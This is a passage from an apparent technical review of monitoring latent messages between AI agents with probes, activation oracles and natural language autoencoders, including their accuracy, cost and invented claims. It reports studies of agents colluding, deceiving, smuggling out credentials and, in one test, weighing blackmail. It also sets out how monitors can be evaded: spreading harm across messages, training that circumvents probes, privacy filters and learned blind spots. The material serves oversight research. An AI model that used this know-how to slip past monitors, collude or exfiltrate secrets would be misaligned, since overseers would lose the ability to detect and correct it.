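where $s$ is normally 1. If $r_k$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the recorded state is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). A recorded state of (0, 2) gives the same result, because the formula keeps only its direction. An oracle therefore can't report that a vector is unusually large, although unusual size was what gave away the crude alterations in Brito and Baquero's experiment.

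Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles picked the right word from 20 possibilities in 17–65% of cases, depending on the oracle. For one Qwen model, accuracy was 41% with hidden states from a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with states from a layer halfway through. An overseer can't choose the layer when agents send a vector from a fixed one.

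An overseer also needs to know when to believe an answer. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. On the largest Qwen model, the ratings were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. A better measure of confidence was the share of the most common answer when the oracle was asked the same question 20 times with some randomness. In one pair of examples, the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated sampling gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

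The best method was to give the oracle all 20 candidate words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. This improved accuracy for every oracle, and more than doubled it for one. For latent messages, an overseer could offer choices such as "keep the bid low", "bid normally" and "raise the bid". But the oracle then does much the same job as a probe, since somebody has to think of the possible answers first. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need new training for each new question.

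The wording of the question can also affect the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which rephrasing a question moved the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The paper also points out that an oracle can build a plausible story around the question, so if an overseer asks whether a message proposes collusion, a "yes" may come more from the question than from the vector.

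### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Sinha tried on agents that had read planted instructions, works without a question. Both of its models start as copies of the model whose vectors they will describe: a verbaliser $V$ that turns a vector $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ that rebuilds the vector from $z$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to make the average reconstruction error as small as possible:

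$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

At each training step, the software puts the vector into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token. The rest of the prompt, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces, asks for two or three snippets of text describing the vector. The verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor produces a vector from each. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely, and ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

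Both models need initial fine-tuning, because a verbaliser that has never received a hidden state in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned the pair on hidden states matched with summaries of the text that had produced them. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries. Without the initial fine-tuning, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

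Researchers report reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained. If guessing the average vector every time gives a squared error of 0.8, and the NLA's squared error is 0.2, the NLA explains 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 60–80%.

The main advantage of translation is that its descriptions are open-ended, so they can reveal problems nobody has built a probe for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its hidden states mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

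In another test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, without access to the training data they had used to implant it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using an NLA raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3% to 12–15%, so the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

An NLA can also reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings tested, Qwen did better from descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model may not need the descriptions. But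 with a latent message, there may be no text to read.

### How much of the text is invented?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked NLA descriptions against the text the model had been reading. They split each description into claims, and a language model judged whether the text supported each one. In another test, a model that saw only the description had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. The table gives the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

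| Model described | Right continuation picked | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be very informative even when most of its claims lack support. One source text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The description correctly showed that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three different names, all invented.

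The last column measures claims that the text doesn't support, which aren't necessarily false about the vector. A correct claim about what the model is planning to write counts as unsupported if the text doesn't mention it. But the overseer of a latent message has no source text to check and can't easily tell an accurate claim about a plan from an invented one.

Training rewards only reconstruction, so it doesn't remove the inventions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the vector, but not that it correctly describes what the vector does. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, summarised by Denamganaï, supports this. They started one NLA from ordinary descriptions and another from deliberately implausible ones. After training, the first explained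 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The reconstructor can evidently learn to use false statements as a code.

Further training may make the problem worse. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims. Both groups used much the same method, so the difference may come from the models or from how each group counted claims.

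Two changes to training partly address the problem of unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues added a reward for descriptions that narrow down the range of possible vectors, which slowed the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a language model rewards claims that the source text confirms and penalises those it contradicts. This made the claims much more accurate, but when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

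Readers can also trust some claims in a description more than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims appearing in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A latent message consisting of a single vector has no neighbours to compare. The overseer could instead generate several descriptions of that vector, but any error the verbaliser makes consistently would appear in all of them.

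### Can a reader tell a true account from a nearly true one?

For an overseer, the important part of a message may be a single detail. For example, "the inspection passed" and "the inspection failed" share a theme and most of their words but report opposite results. Denamganaï's October 2026 draft tests whether an NLA can support such distinctions.

The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one hidden state from each of 40 conversations. The verbaliser's own description served as the true account. In the easy test, Denamganaï compared it with descriptions of hidden states from eight other conversations. In the hard test, the rivals were copies of the true account in which another model had changed one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The judge was the NLA's own reconstructor, which turned each account $c$ into a vector and measured how closely its direction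 matched that of the real one:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\,h\big)$$

The true account won all 320 comparisons in the easy test. It won only 60.2% of comparisons with accounts that contained one false claim, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval of 47.1–72.8% includes the 50% expected from guessing.

The hard test is difficult because changing one token in the description barely affects the error. The reconstructor's output typically misses the real vector by about 22 degrees. The one-token change moves that output by only 1.6 degrees, mostly neither toward nor away from the real vector, so the error grows by just 0.06 degrees on average. Rewording the account without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The judge therefore penalised a reworded true account more than a false one that kept nearly all the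 original wording.

The 60.2% is only a rough estimate, because it comes from a single-author draft with one NLA and a small sample. The judge was the reconstructor, which trained alongside the verbaliser and compares each account with the real vector. A human overseer can't do that, so Denamganaï treats the result as an upper limit on what a person could get from the descriptions. But comparing directions may not be the best way to use that information. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output scored 0.903 at separating original descriptions from ones with altered wording, while comparing directions scored 0.533. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried that classifier on the rivals with false claims.

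The experiment also assumes that the original description is true, which is a more serious problem. Lek and colleagues found that the text didn't support 92.6% of the claims from a released NLA for the same Qwen model. If many of the "true" descriptions contained an invented detail, and the rival replaced it with another invention, neither was the right choice, and the score would move towards 50%. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on single claims in these descriptions, but it can't show how much of the failure comes from the verbaliser and how much from the judge.

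### Translating a message after a link

Existing translators are built for hidden states from a particular model and layer. A link's output is neither the sender's hidden state nor, in many systems, an ordinary hidden state of the receiver. In Kaur and colleagues' handoff, for example, it takes the place of a token embedding. An NLA trained on the sender might still describe the link's output fluently, and nothing in the text would show that the input was unlike its training data.

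The overseer can translate at any of the three places where a probe can go, with the same trade-offs. Existing translators may work on the sender's or receiver's hidden state, but translating the message itself requires a translator trained on the link's output.

That training could become expensive, because a platform with several models and several kinds of task could end up with many links, each needing its own translator. Gazzaev and colleagues built their channels as adapters for specific tasks, and reusing one on a different kind of task brought no detectable benefit. NLAs have an advantage because most of their training needs only vectors, not correct answers. A developer could collect messages from the link, train the NLA first on summaries of what the sender had read, and then train it to reconstruct the messages.

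The result would still need checking. Cheng and colleagues' private pairings of names and code words offer a way to check it, because the researchers know exactly which facts the sender has. One test could have an oracle choose among the four code words for a given name, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A second test could check whether an NLA's description fits the true pairing better than a version with one code word changed. If the translator failed where the receiver succeeded, the message would contain information that the receiver could use but the translator could not.

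### Translating a KV cache

A translator that takes one vector is poorly suited to KV caches, because the caches that agents relay cover every token, attention head and layer (*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, 2026). For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed earlier, a 1,000-token cache holds as many numbers as 16,000 hidden states.

The numbers are also of a different kind. As *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) explains, a layer computes its keys and values by multiplying its input $x$ by two learned matrices:

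$$k = W_K\,x, \qquad v = W_V\,x$$

In that Llama model, $x$ has 4,096 numbers per token, while the key and value have 1,024 each. Together they have half as many numbers as $x$, so software can't recover $x$ exactly from one layer's cache entry. A developer could train a mapping that estimates hidden states from several layers of the cache, or train the translator on keys and values directly.

Bazzani and Mossing show that an NLA can at least read more than one vector. Their extended verbaliser receives hidden states from 28 layers at one position, plus a weighted summary of the earlier positions. Another version can read averages over up to 256 positions, which would reduce the descriptions needed for a 1,000-token cache from 1,000 to four. But averaging has the same drawback as it does for probes. In one test, a secret word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, and the wider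 the average, the less often the description revealed it. Wider averages made it easier to detect passages in which the model had made something up, until the window grew longer than the passage. These tests used hidden states, so a version for caches would need its own training.

A simpler option is to have the receiving agent translate the message as part of its job, since a compatible model can continue directly from a cache. In the default setup of *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, a planning agent passes its cache to a critic, which is prompted to write out the original plan in words before commenting on it.

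An overseer could do the same with a copy of the cache and a separate copy of the model that has no tools. But a convincing answer wouldn't prove that the plan came from the cache, because the critic also has the question in its prompt and could generate a sensible plan from that alone. Giving it the cache from a different question would help to test this, since a plan that comes from the cache should change to match. The copy might also follow an instruction planted in the cache instead of reporting it. Wang and colleagues' trained reader avoids that risk by estimating the answers to chosen factual questions, but it can't produce an open-ended account.

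### What it costs to translate everything

A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers performs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. An 8-billion-parameter translator that writes 100 words therefore needs

$$2 \times 8\ \text{billion} \times 100 = 1.6\ \text{trillion operations}$$

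This estimate counts each word as one token and leaves out the compute for reading the prompt. It is about 200 million times the compute the probe uses. Real NLAs use more because, according to Anthropic, they output hundreds of tokens for each vector. At 300 tokens, the figure is 4.8 trillion. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Sampling an oracle's answer 20 times to measure its confidence multiplies the compute for writing the answer by 20.

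A more useful comparison is with the text message that the sender avoided writing. If the sender also has 8 billion parameters, writing 100 words would have taken the same 1.6 trillion operations. Translating every latent message into 100 words therefore uses as much computation as the sender saved by not writing text. The agents can still finish sooner if the translation runs separately, but not if the platform holds each message until somebody has checked it.

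Whether translating every message is practical depends on the kind of message. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second on this work could translate 10,000 single-vector messages in under three minutes. If each of the 10,000 messages is a 1,000-token cache, describing every position at just one layer would take the same chip about 44 hours. Covering all 32 layers for 10,000 messages a day would require about 60 chips running around the clock.

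Somebody also has to read the descriptions. Ten thousand of them, at 100 words each, come to a million words, or about 67 hours of reading at 250 words per minute. In practice, another language model would have to do most of the judging, which adds its own cost and errors.

### Translating only what a probe flags

An overseer can avoid most of this computation by scoring every message with a probe and translating only those that score above the cut-off. At the 2% setting in the earlier example, the deception probe would flag 2,055 of 100,000 messages, 57 of them deceptive, so the overseer would avoid about 98% of the translations. Scoring all 100,000 messages takes about 0.8 billion operations, far fewer than a single translation takes.

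The scheme inherits every miss of the probe. The other 43 deceptive messages never reach the translator, however good it is. The translator can only lower the number caught:

$$\text{overall recall} = \text{probe recall} \times \text{translator recall on flagged messages}$$

Suppose the translator and whoever reads its output recognise 80% of the deceptive messages they receive and wrongly flag 10% of the honest ones. They would then catch about 45 of the 100 deceptive messages and raise about 200 false alarms. Almost one in five alarms would be correct, compared with about one in 36 for the probe alone. The 80% and 10% are illustrative, and the two stages' errors may not be independent.

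A second stage also makes it reasonable to loosen the first. At the 5% setting, the same probe caught every deceptive run in its small test. An overseer using that setting would translate 5,095 messages instead of 2,055 and still avoid 95% of the translations. If the overseer can translate that many messages, the extra recall is worth the additional translations.

A harmless-looking translation isn't enough to dismiss an alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude on a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer, and in some runs it wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA descriptions missed this in many cases, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per response. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. For a serious alarm, the overseer should also run a matched control.

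To look for bad messages that the probe misses, the overseer can translate a random sample of the unflagged messages. This is slow when bad messages are rare. In the example with the 2% setting, if the 100,000 messages arrive daily, translating 1% of the unflagged ones would take about 980 translations a day. Each day's sample would have about a 35% chance of including any of the 43 bad messages that the probe missed, but over a few weeks the samples would probably include several. If a reader recognises one, the developer can look for similar messages, confirm them with matched controls and add them to the probe's training data.

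## What does each approach miss, and can agents exploit it?

A probe misses content it wasn't trained to detect, a translation misses whatever the description leaves out, and a neutral-only monitor misses harm that looks ordinary. Agents can benefit from these gaps without knowing about them, because training that rewards low monitor scores can move messages into the gaps. Most of the evidence comes from single models, so applying it to latent messages between agents is partly inference.

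### What each monitor covers

Ten linear probes reduce a vector $x$ of 4,096 numbers to ten scores:

$$s = Wx + b, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{10 \times 4096}$$

Any change $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$ leaves all ten scores the same, and these changes span at least 4,086 of the 4,096 dimensions. The problem is smaller than this count implies, because latent messages vary along only a small share of the directions and the receiver may ignore many of the others. But in the attack on Wang and colleagues' reader, changes that never reached the reader still steered the receiver. Adding probes helps only if the developer knows what else to look for.

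Denamganaï gives a general definition of what a monitor can establish. Let $\pi$ be a complete run of the model, $T(\pi)$ everything that is true of the run, and $X(\pi)$ the part of it that the monitor receives. An input $x$ settles only the claims that hold in every run that could have produced it:

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap_{\pi:\,X(\pi)=x} T(\pi)$$

A probe can give different lies the same score. If one seller lies about an inspection and another lies about a delivery date, both messages might score 0.9, and the score wouldn't show which lie each seller told, even if the vectors differed. A text description might mention the delivery date but omit a sign of dishonesty that the probe detects. Both methods derive their output from the vector, so neither can resolve what the vector leaves ambiguous.

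Translation doesn't need a list of properties to look for, but the length of the description limits what it can convey. Liu estimates that a token carries at most 17 bits, so a 100-token description carries at most 1,700 bits, about 4% of a hidden state's raw capacity. Much of that capacity probably holds nothing useful, but the description still has to leave things out, and the translator's training determines what it omits. NLA training favours the details that most help the reconstructor, and a single harmful detail may help very little.

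Although the translated descriptions are open-ended, a language model that judges them will also usually check only for a list of things chosen in advance. An overseer can still search stored descriptions again when a new concern comes up.

Like translation, a neutral-only monitor needs no list of bad properties, but like a probe, it produces only a score. It covers every direction, but it is worse at detecting a shift in a single direction than a probe trained on that direction. Suppose a message consists of 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, and a harmful message shifts one of them by four standard deviations. A probe on that number, with a false-positive rate of 5%, would catch 99% of such messages. The averaged distance used in the first layer of the auction monitor would catch only about 7%, because random variation in the other 4,095 numbers hides the shift.

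### Harm spread over many messages

All three methods have trouble when a sender splits harmful content into many parts. A translator might turn the parts into innocent phrases such as "item three" or "wait a round". Every part might fall within the normal range of a neutral-only monitor, and a probe might score each one only slightly above average.

Combining a probe's scores helps only a little when an instruction is spread over many messages. Suppose a complete collusive instruction raises one message's score by three standard deviations. With the cut-off at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 75% of such messages. Now suppose the sender spreads the same instruction evenly over 36 messages. If ordinary variation is independent between messages, the sum of the 36 scores still rises by three single-message standard deviations, but the sum's own standard deviation is $\sqrt{36}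 = 6$ times as large. The rise is only half the sum's standard deviation, so a test on the sum catches about 3% of cases at the same false-positive rate.

A cartel that has to signal in every round is easier to detect. If each of 36 messages raises the score by half a standard deviation, the total rises by 18 of those standard deviations, which is three standard deviations of the total, and the same test again catches 75%. In both cases, the overseer has to know which messages belong together.

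A matched control has a similar weakness, because replacing one of the 36 messages may barely change the receiver's behaviour. The overseer would have to replace all of a sender's messages in the task and compare the outcomes.

### Why monitors age

Replacing a model or a link changes what the numbers in a message mean. Suppose the old model encodes dishonesty in the first of two numbers. A probe with weights (1, 0) then gives the dishonest message (3, 0) a score of 3. If the new model encodes dishonesty in the second number, the equivalent message is (0, 3), which the old probe scores 0 even though the information is still there.

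Differences between models can make a monitor less reliable even when no model is replaced. Kaur and colleagues found that their auction monitor's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.854 across model families. If four models communicate over twelve directed links, replacing one model affects six links, and the developer has to retest, and probably refit, every monitor on those six.

A method can work on a new model and still raise far more false alarms there. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that obey a planted instruction to smuggle out a password or other credential, for example in a cipher or in the first letters of successive lines. The researchers applied probes to the agents' hidden states as the agents wrote text, not to latent messages. For each of eight models, they trained a probe on eight kinds of encoding and tested it on a ninth. They also gave three of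 the models 46 harmless tasks that involve encoding, such as explaining Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters.

| Model | AUROC on unseen encodings | Harmless encoding tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.997 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.975 | 18.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.000 | 100% |

The Phi probe had a perfect AUROC but the worst possible false-positive rate. The AUROC measured only how well the probe separated output that contained an encoding from output that didn't, so the probe could score perfectly and still react to harmless work on encodings. An overseer who checked only the AUROC would have chosen Phi as the safest model to monitor.

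Revankar and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite establish their conclusion that no linear probe could separate covert from harmless encoding in Phi's hidden states. The 100% false-positive rate comes from one probe at one cut-off, and the plot in which the groups overlap covers only two dimensions. A probe trained on data that labelled harmless encoding tasks as harmless might find a difference in other dimensions, much as the clean twins in Kale and Vishwanath's study improved injection probes. On Mistral, calibrating with 200 harmless examples about encoding lowered the false-positive rate to about 5%.

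Small technical changes can harm a probe's accuracy as much as a new model can. The MIRAGE probe rescales each vector in two steps before scoring it. On the same hidden states from Qwen-7B, leaving out either step raised the false-positive rate on ordinary tasks from 0% to 83–97%. A retrained link that changed the scale of its output could have a similar effect.

Running the harmless tasks on a new model takes a few GPU-hours, so Revankar and colleagues suggest using them to check whether the model is suitable for monitoring. A platform could run the same check on every new link, using harmless messages that resemble the harmful ones.

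### Do privacy filters also hide messages from overseers?

Developers may alter latent messages deliberately to protect private information. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, describe a small network that changes a KV cache before the sender passes it on. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the sender's private input from the altered cache, which means reducing its reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$. The network learns to minimise

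$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

This rewards it for keeping the cache useful to the receiver and for making the decoder fail. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on privacy.

In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, the decoder recovered private inputs from ordinary caches in 87.1% of cases and from altered ones in 21.6%. Altering the caches reduced task accuracy only from 72% to 71%, but it reduced the helpfulness score from 0.78 to 0.71. The protection also depends on the size of the attacker's decoder. In a test with a smaller $\beta$, a small decoder succeeded in 28.5% of cases and a large one in 36.5%.

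These experiments measure privacy and usefulness, not whether a safety monitor still works on the altered caches. There is reason to expect it to work less well, because a network that learns to hide private text may remove evidence an overseer needs. Asif and colleagues count retrieved documents among the private inputs, and someone might plant an instruction in one. A collusion brief or a failed inspection report could also count as private.

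Altering the caches would probably degrade translation more than probing. A translator does much the same job as the decoder that the network learned to defeat, while a probe needs only enough information to answer one yes-or-no question. A probe trained on altered caches might therefore still work.

An overseer with access to the sender can avoid most of the problem by scoring the cache before the filter changes it. An overseer who receives only the altered cache should compare a probe fitted on original caches with one fitted on altered caches, at several values of $\beta$.

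The results also show that information accumulates across messages. When Asif and colleagues trained each agent's filter separately, the attacker succeeded in 25.9% of cases in the four-agent chain, compared with 21.6% when they trained the filters together. This accumulation is bad for privacy, but it suggests that a monitor could learn more by combining messages.

### When the score becomes a training target

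A low probe score is evidence of honesty only if nothing has selected messages for scoring low. Suppose 10% of messages are collusive, and a probe gives low scores to 95% of honest messages and 10% of collusive ones. Then only about 1% of low-scoring messages are collusive. If the developer trains the agents to keep the score low, training may reduce collusion, or it may only change how collusion appears in the vectors. If it only changes how collusion appears, and 99% of both kinds of message now score low, the chance that a low-scoring message is collusive is 10%, the same as for messages overall, so the score provides no information.

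*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models have learned to escape fixed probes while keeping the behaviour that the probes should detect. Overseers therefore can't treat a near-zero probe reading as evidence that the behaviour is under control (*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, 2026).

This can happen without any agent intending it. Training favours any change that lowers the loss, and the loss can fall either because the behaviour improves or because the same behaviour becomes harder to detect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect "circumvention" because the more common term, "obfuscation", suggests an intent to conceal.

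Using a probe in training doesn't always ruin the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* found that fixed probes failed as a training signal, but updating the probes throughout training made models less harmful and more honest. The change was sometimes unexpected. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model treated "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish and wrote a recipe for chicken fajitas.

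Fel and colleagues used the same harmfulness test and got a better result with a fixed direction than with updated probes. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies used the score differently in training. In the earlier study, training adjusted the model's hidden states directly to lower the score. In the later one, a frozen copy of the original model supplied the score, and training used it only to reward some outputs over others. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when training didn't use its score to adjust the hidden states directly.

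Latent messages are more exposed to direct pressure than text messages, because training can adjust each number in a latent vector, whereas text is made of discrete tokens. Huzaifa and colleagues trained their links without a penalty for raising alarms, but a developer troubled by false alarms might add one. That penalty would act on the same numbers that the monitor scores.

Retraining a link also takes little compute. Gazzaev and colleagues trained their channel around frozen models, so the messages can change while the agents stay the same. LCGuard gives an idea of how much compute is needed, though it doesn't link different models. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, it adds about 16.8 million parameters, roughly 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and takes three to eight hours to train.

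Frequent retraining can favour links that evade the probe, even if no monitor score enters the loss. Suppose one link in 20 happens to hide collusion from the probe. A developer who trains 20 versions has a 64% chance of producing at least one such link. If the developer then keeps the version that raises the fewest alarms, hiding collusion makes a version more likely to be kept.

To evade a monitor deliberately, an agent would have to predict how the monitor will respond and control its own vectors. In the study mentioned earlier where agents knew about the monitoring, probes sometimes lost recall. Revankar and colleagues tried several kinds of attack on their probe, including 120 trials with adapted prompts. Every attack that kept the score below the alarm level also made the encoded secret unusable. They claim this pattern only within the limits they tested, and they didn't try training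 the agent. The trade-off between avoiding the alarm and keeping the information usable may be weaker for latent messages, because developers can train a link to convey the same information in a different form.

### Translators can learn blind spots too

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that activation oracles worked worse when trained on hidden states from the model they would examine. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hold a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and give hints without saying it. They then trained oracles on hidden states from either the original model or one of these copies, and asked each oracle to name the secret word. The table gives the results for copies trained only on the word game.

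| Source of the oracle's training data | Exact word named | Word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle's blind spot is specific to the word in the copies it was trained on. When a copy held both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" copies gave "leaf" a low probability but "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on "moon" copies did the reverse. A linear probe on the oracle's hidden states still identified the word far more often than chance, so the information was present inside the oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18–23 partly restored its answers, so the problem seems to lie in how those layers turn the information into words.

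A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in every training vector but almost never affected the correct answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An oracle trained on a cartel's messages could likewise learn to omit the cartel's permanent goal, and a neutral-only monitor fitted on the same messages would similarly treat the cartel's signals as normal.

The study used one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse any request for the word. The results are still a reason to keep an oracle trained on the original model and compare its answers with those of any newer oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva's probe suggests a further check, in which an overseer probes the oracle for information missing from its answers.

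The two halves of an NLA could develop a private code, because training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not a person can understand the descriptions. Denamganaï tested for this by having another model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. If the reconstructor depended on particular words, rewording should have made its output much worse.

The typical rewording did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description of a different conversation. Shuffling the original words did 15.2% as much, but word order also carries meaning in ordinary English, so this isn't strong evidence of a code. About 5% of the rewordings did more than 25% as much damage, although a language-model judge rated their meaning as unchanged, and a person couldn't tell from the text which ones they were.

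The test covered only one released NLA, and the model that reworded its descriptions came from the same family. The result is good evidence against a code based on particular words, but weak evidence against one based on particular claims, because a faithful rewording keeps all the claims in a description, including the false ones. In the experiment by Zhang and Turner described earlier, an NLA seems to have used implausible claims as a code.

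### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to keep at least one monitor out of training. Its scores should not affect the agents' rewards, the loss for a link or the choice between versions. This is hard to maintain because a developer who checks the reserved monitor and changes the system in response starts selecting for low scores, so the monitor is better used for occasional audits. Reserving a near-copy of the training monitor would achieve little, since both would probably miss the same changes.

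Developers can also fit a new probe on fresh data. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, a new probe fitted after training detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model had. Fel and colleagues likewise found that a refitted linear probe could detect the targeted property in most settings. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the information has moved and the old probe needs replacing.

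If neither works, the property may have disappeared from the layer, or it may remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Fel and colleagues show that both can happen. In some of their image models, a classifier that also used products of pairs of numbers could still recover the information. An overseer should therefore try a nonlinear probe and test the agents' behaviour before concluding that the problem has gone.

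Refitting a probe is harder with latent messages. In the text experiments, researchers could run the same labelled texts through the updated model to get new hidden states. A stored latent message still contains the old model's vectors, so the developer has to run the senders again under known conditions. Even then, the new probe learns to detect only the kinds of harm that those conditions produce.

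Monitors that work differently can cover some of each other's gaps. The MIRAGE system scores an agent's hidden states at two points. One score, taken as the agent writes, detects secrets that the agent encodes itself. The other, taken just before the agent starts writing, detects when it is about to have a tool do the encoding. Of 81 attacks, 27 of which the agent refused anyway, the first score caught 31 and the second caught 60. Together they caught 69 and missed 12, close to the roughly 13 that both would have missed if their misses were independent.

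Combining the scores increased coverage but barely improved ranking, with an AUROC of 0.918 compared with 0.913 for the second score alone. Raising an alarm when either score is high also increases false alarms. Both MIRAGE scores depend on the same direction in the same model, so fine-tuning that moved this direction could disable both.

Monitors that measure different things are less likely to fail together. For example, an overseer could probe the sender, run a neutral-only monitor on the link's output, and rerun some interactions with a matched control. A signed manifest would confirm that the receiver got the message the monitor scored. The matched control can catch a message that the first two monitors score as ordinary, but only if the overseer has some reason to rerun that interaction.
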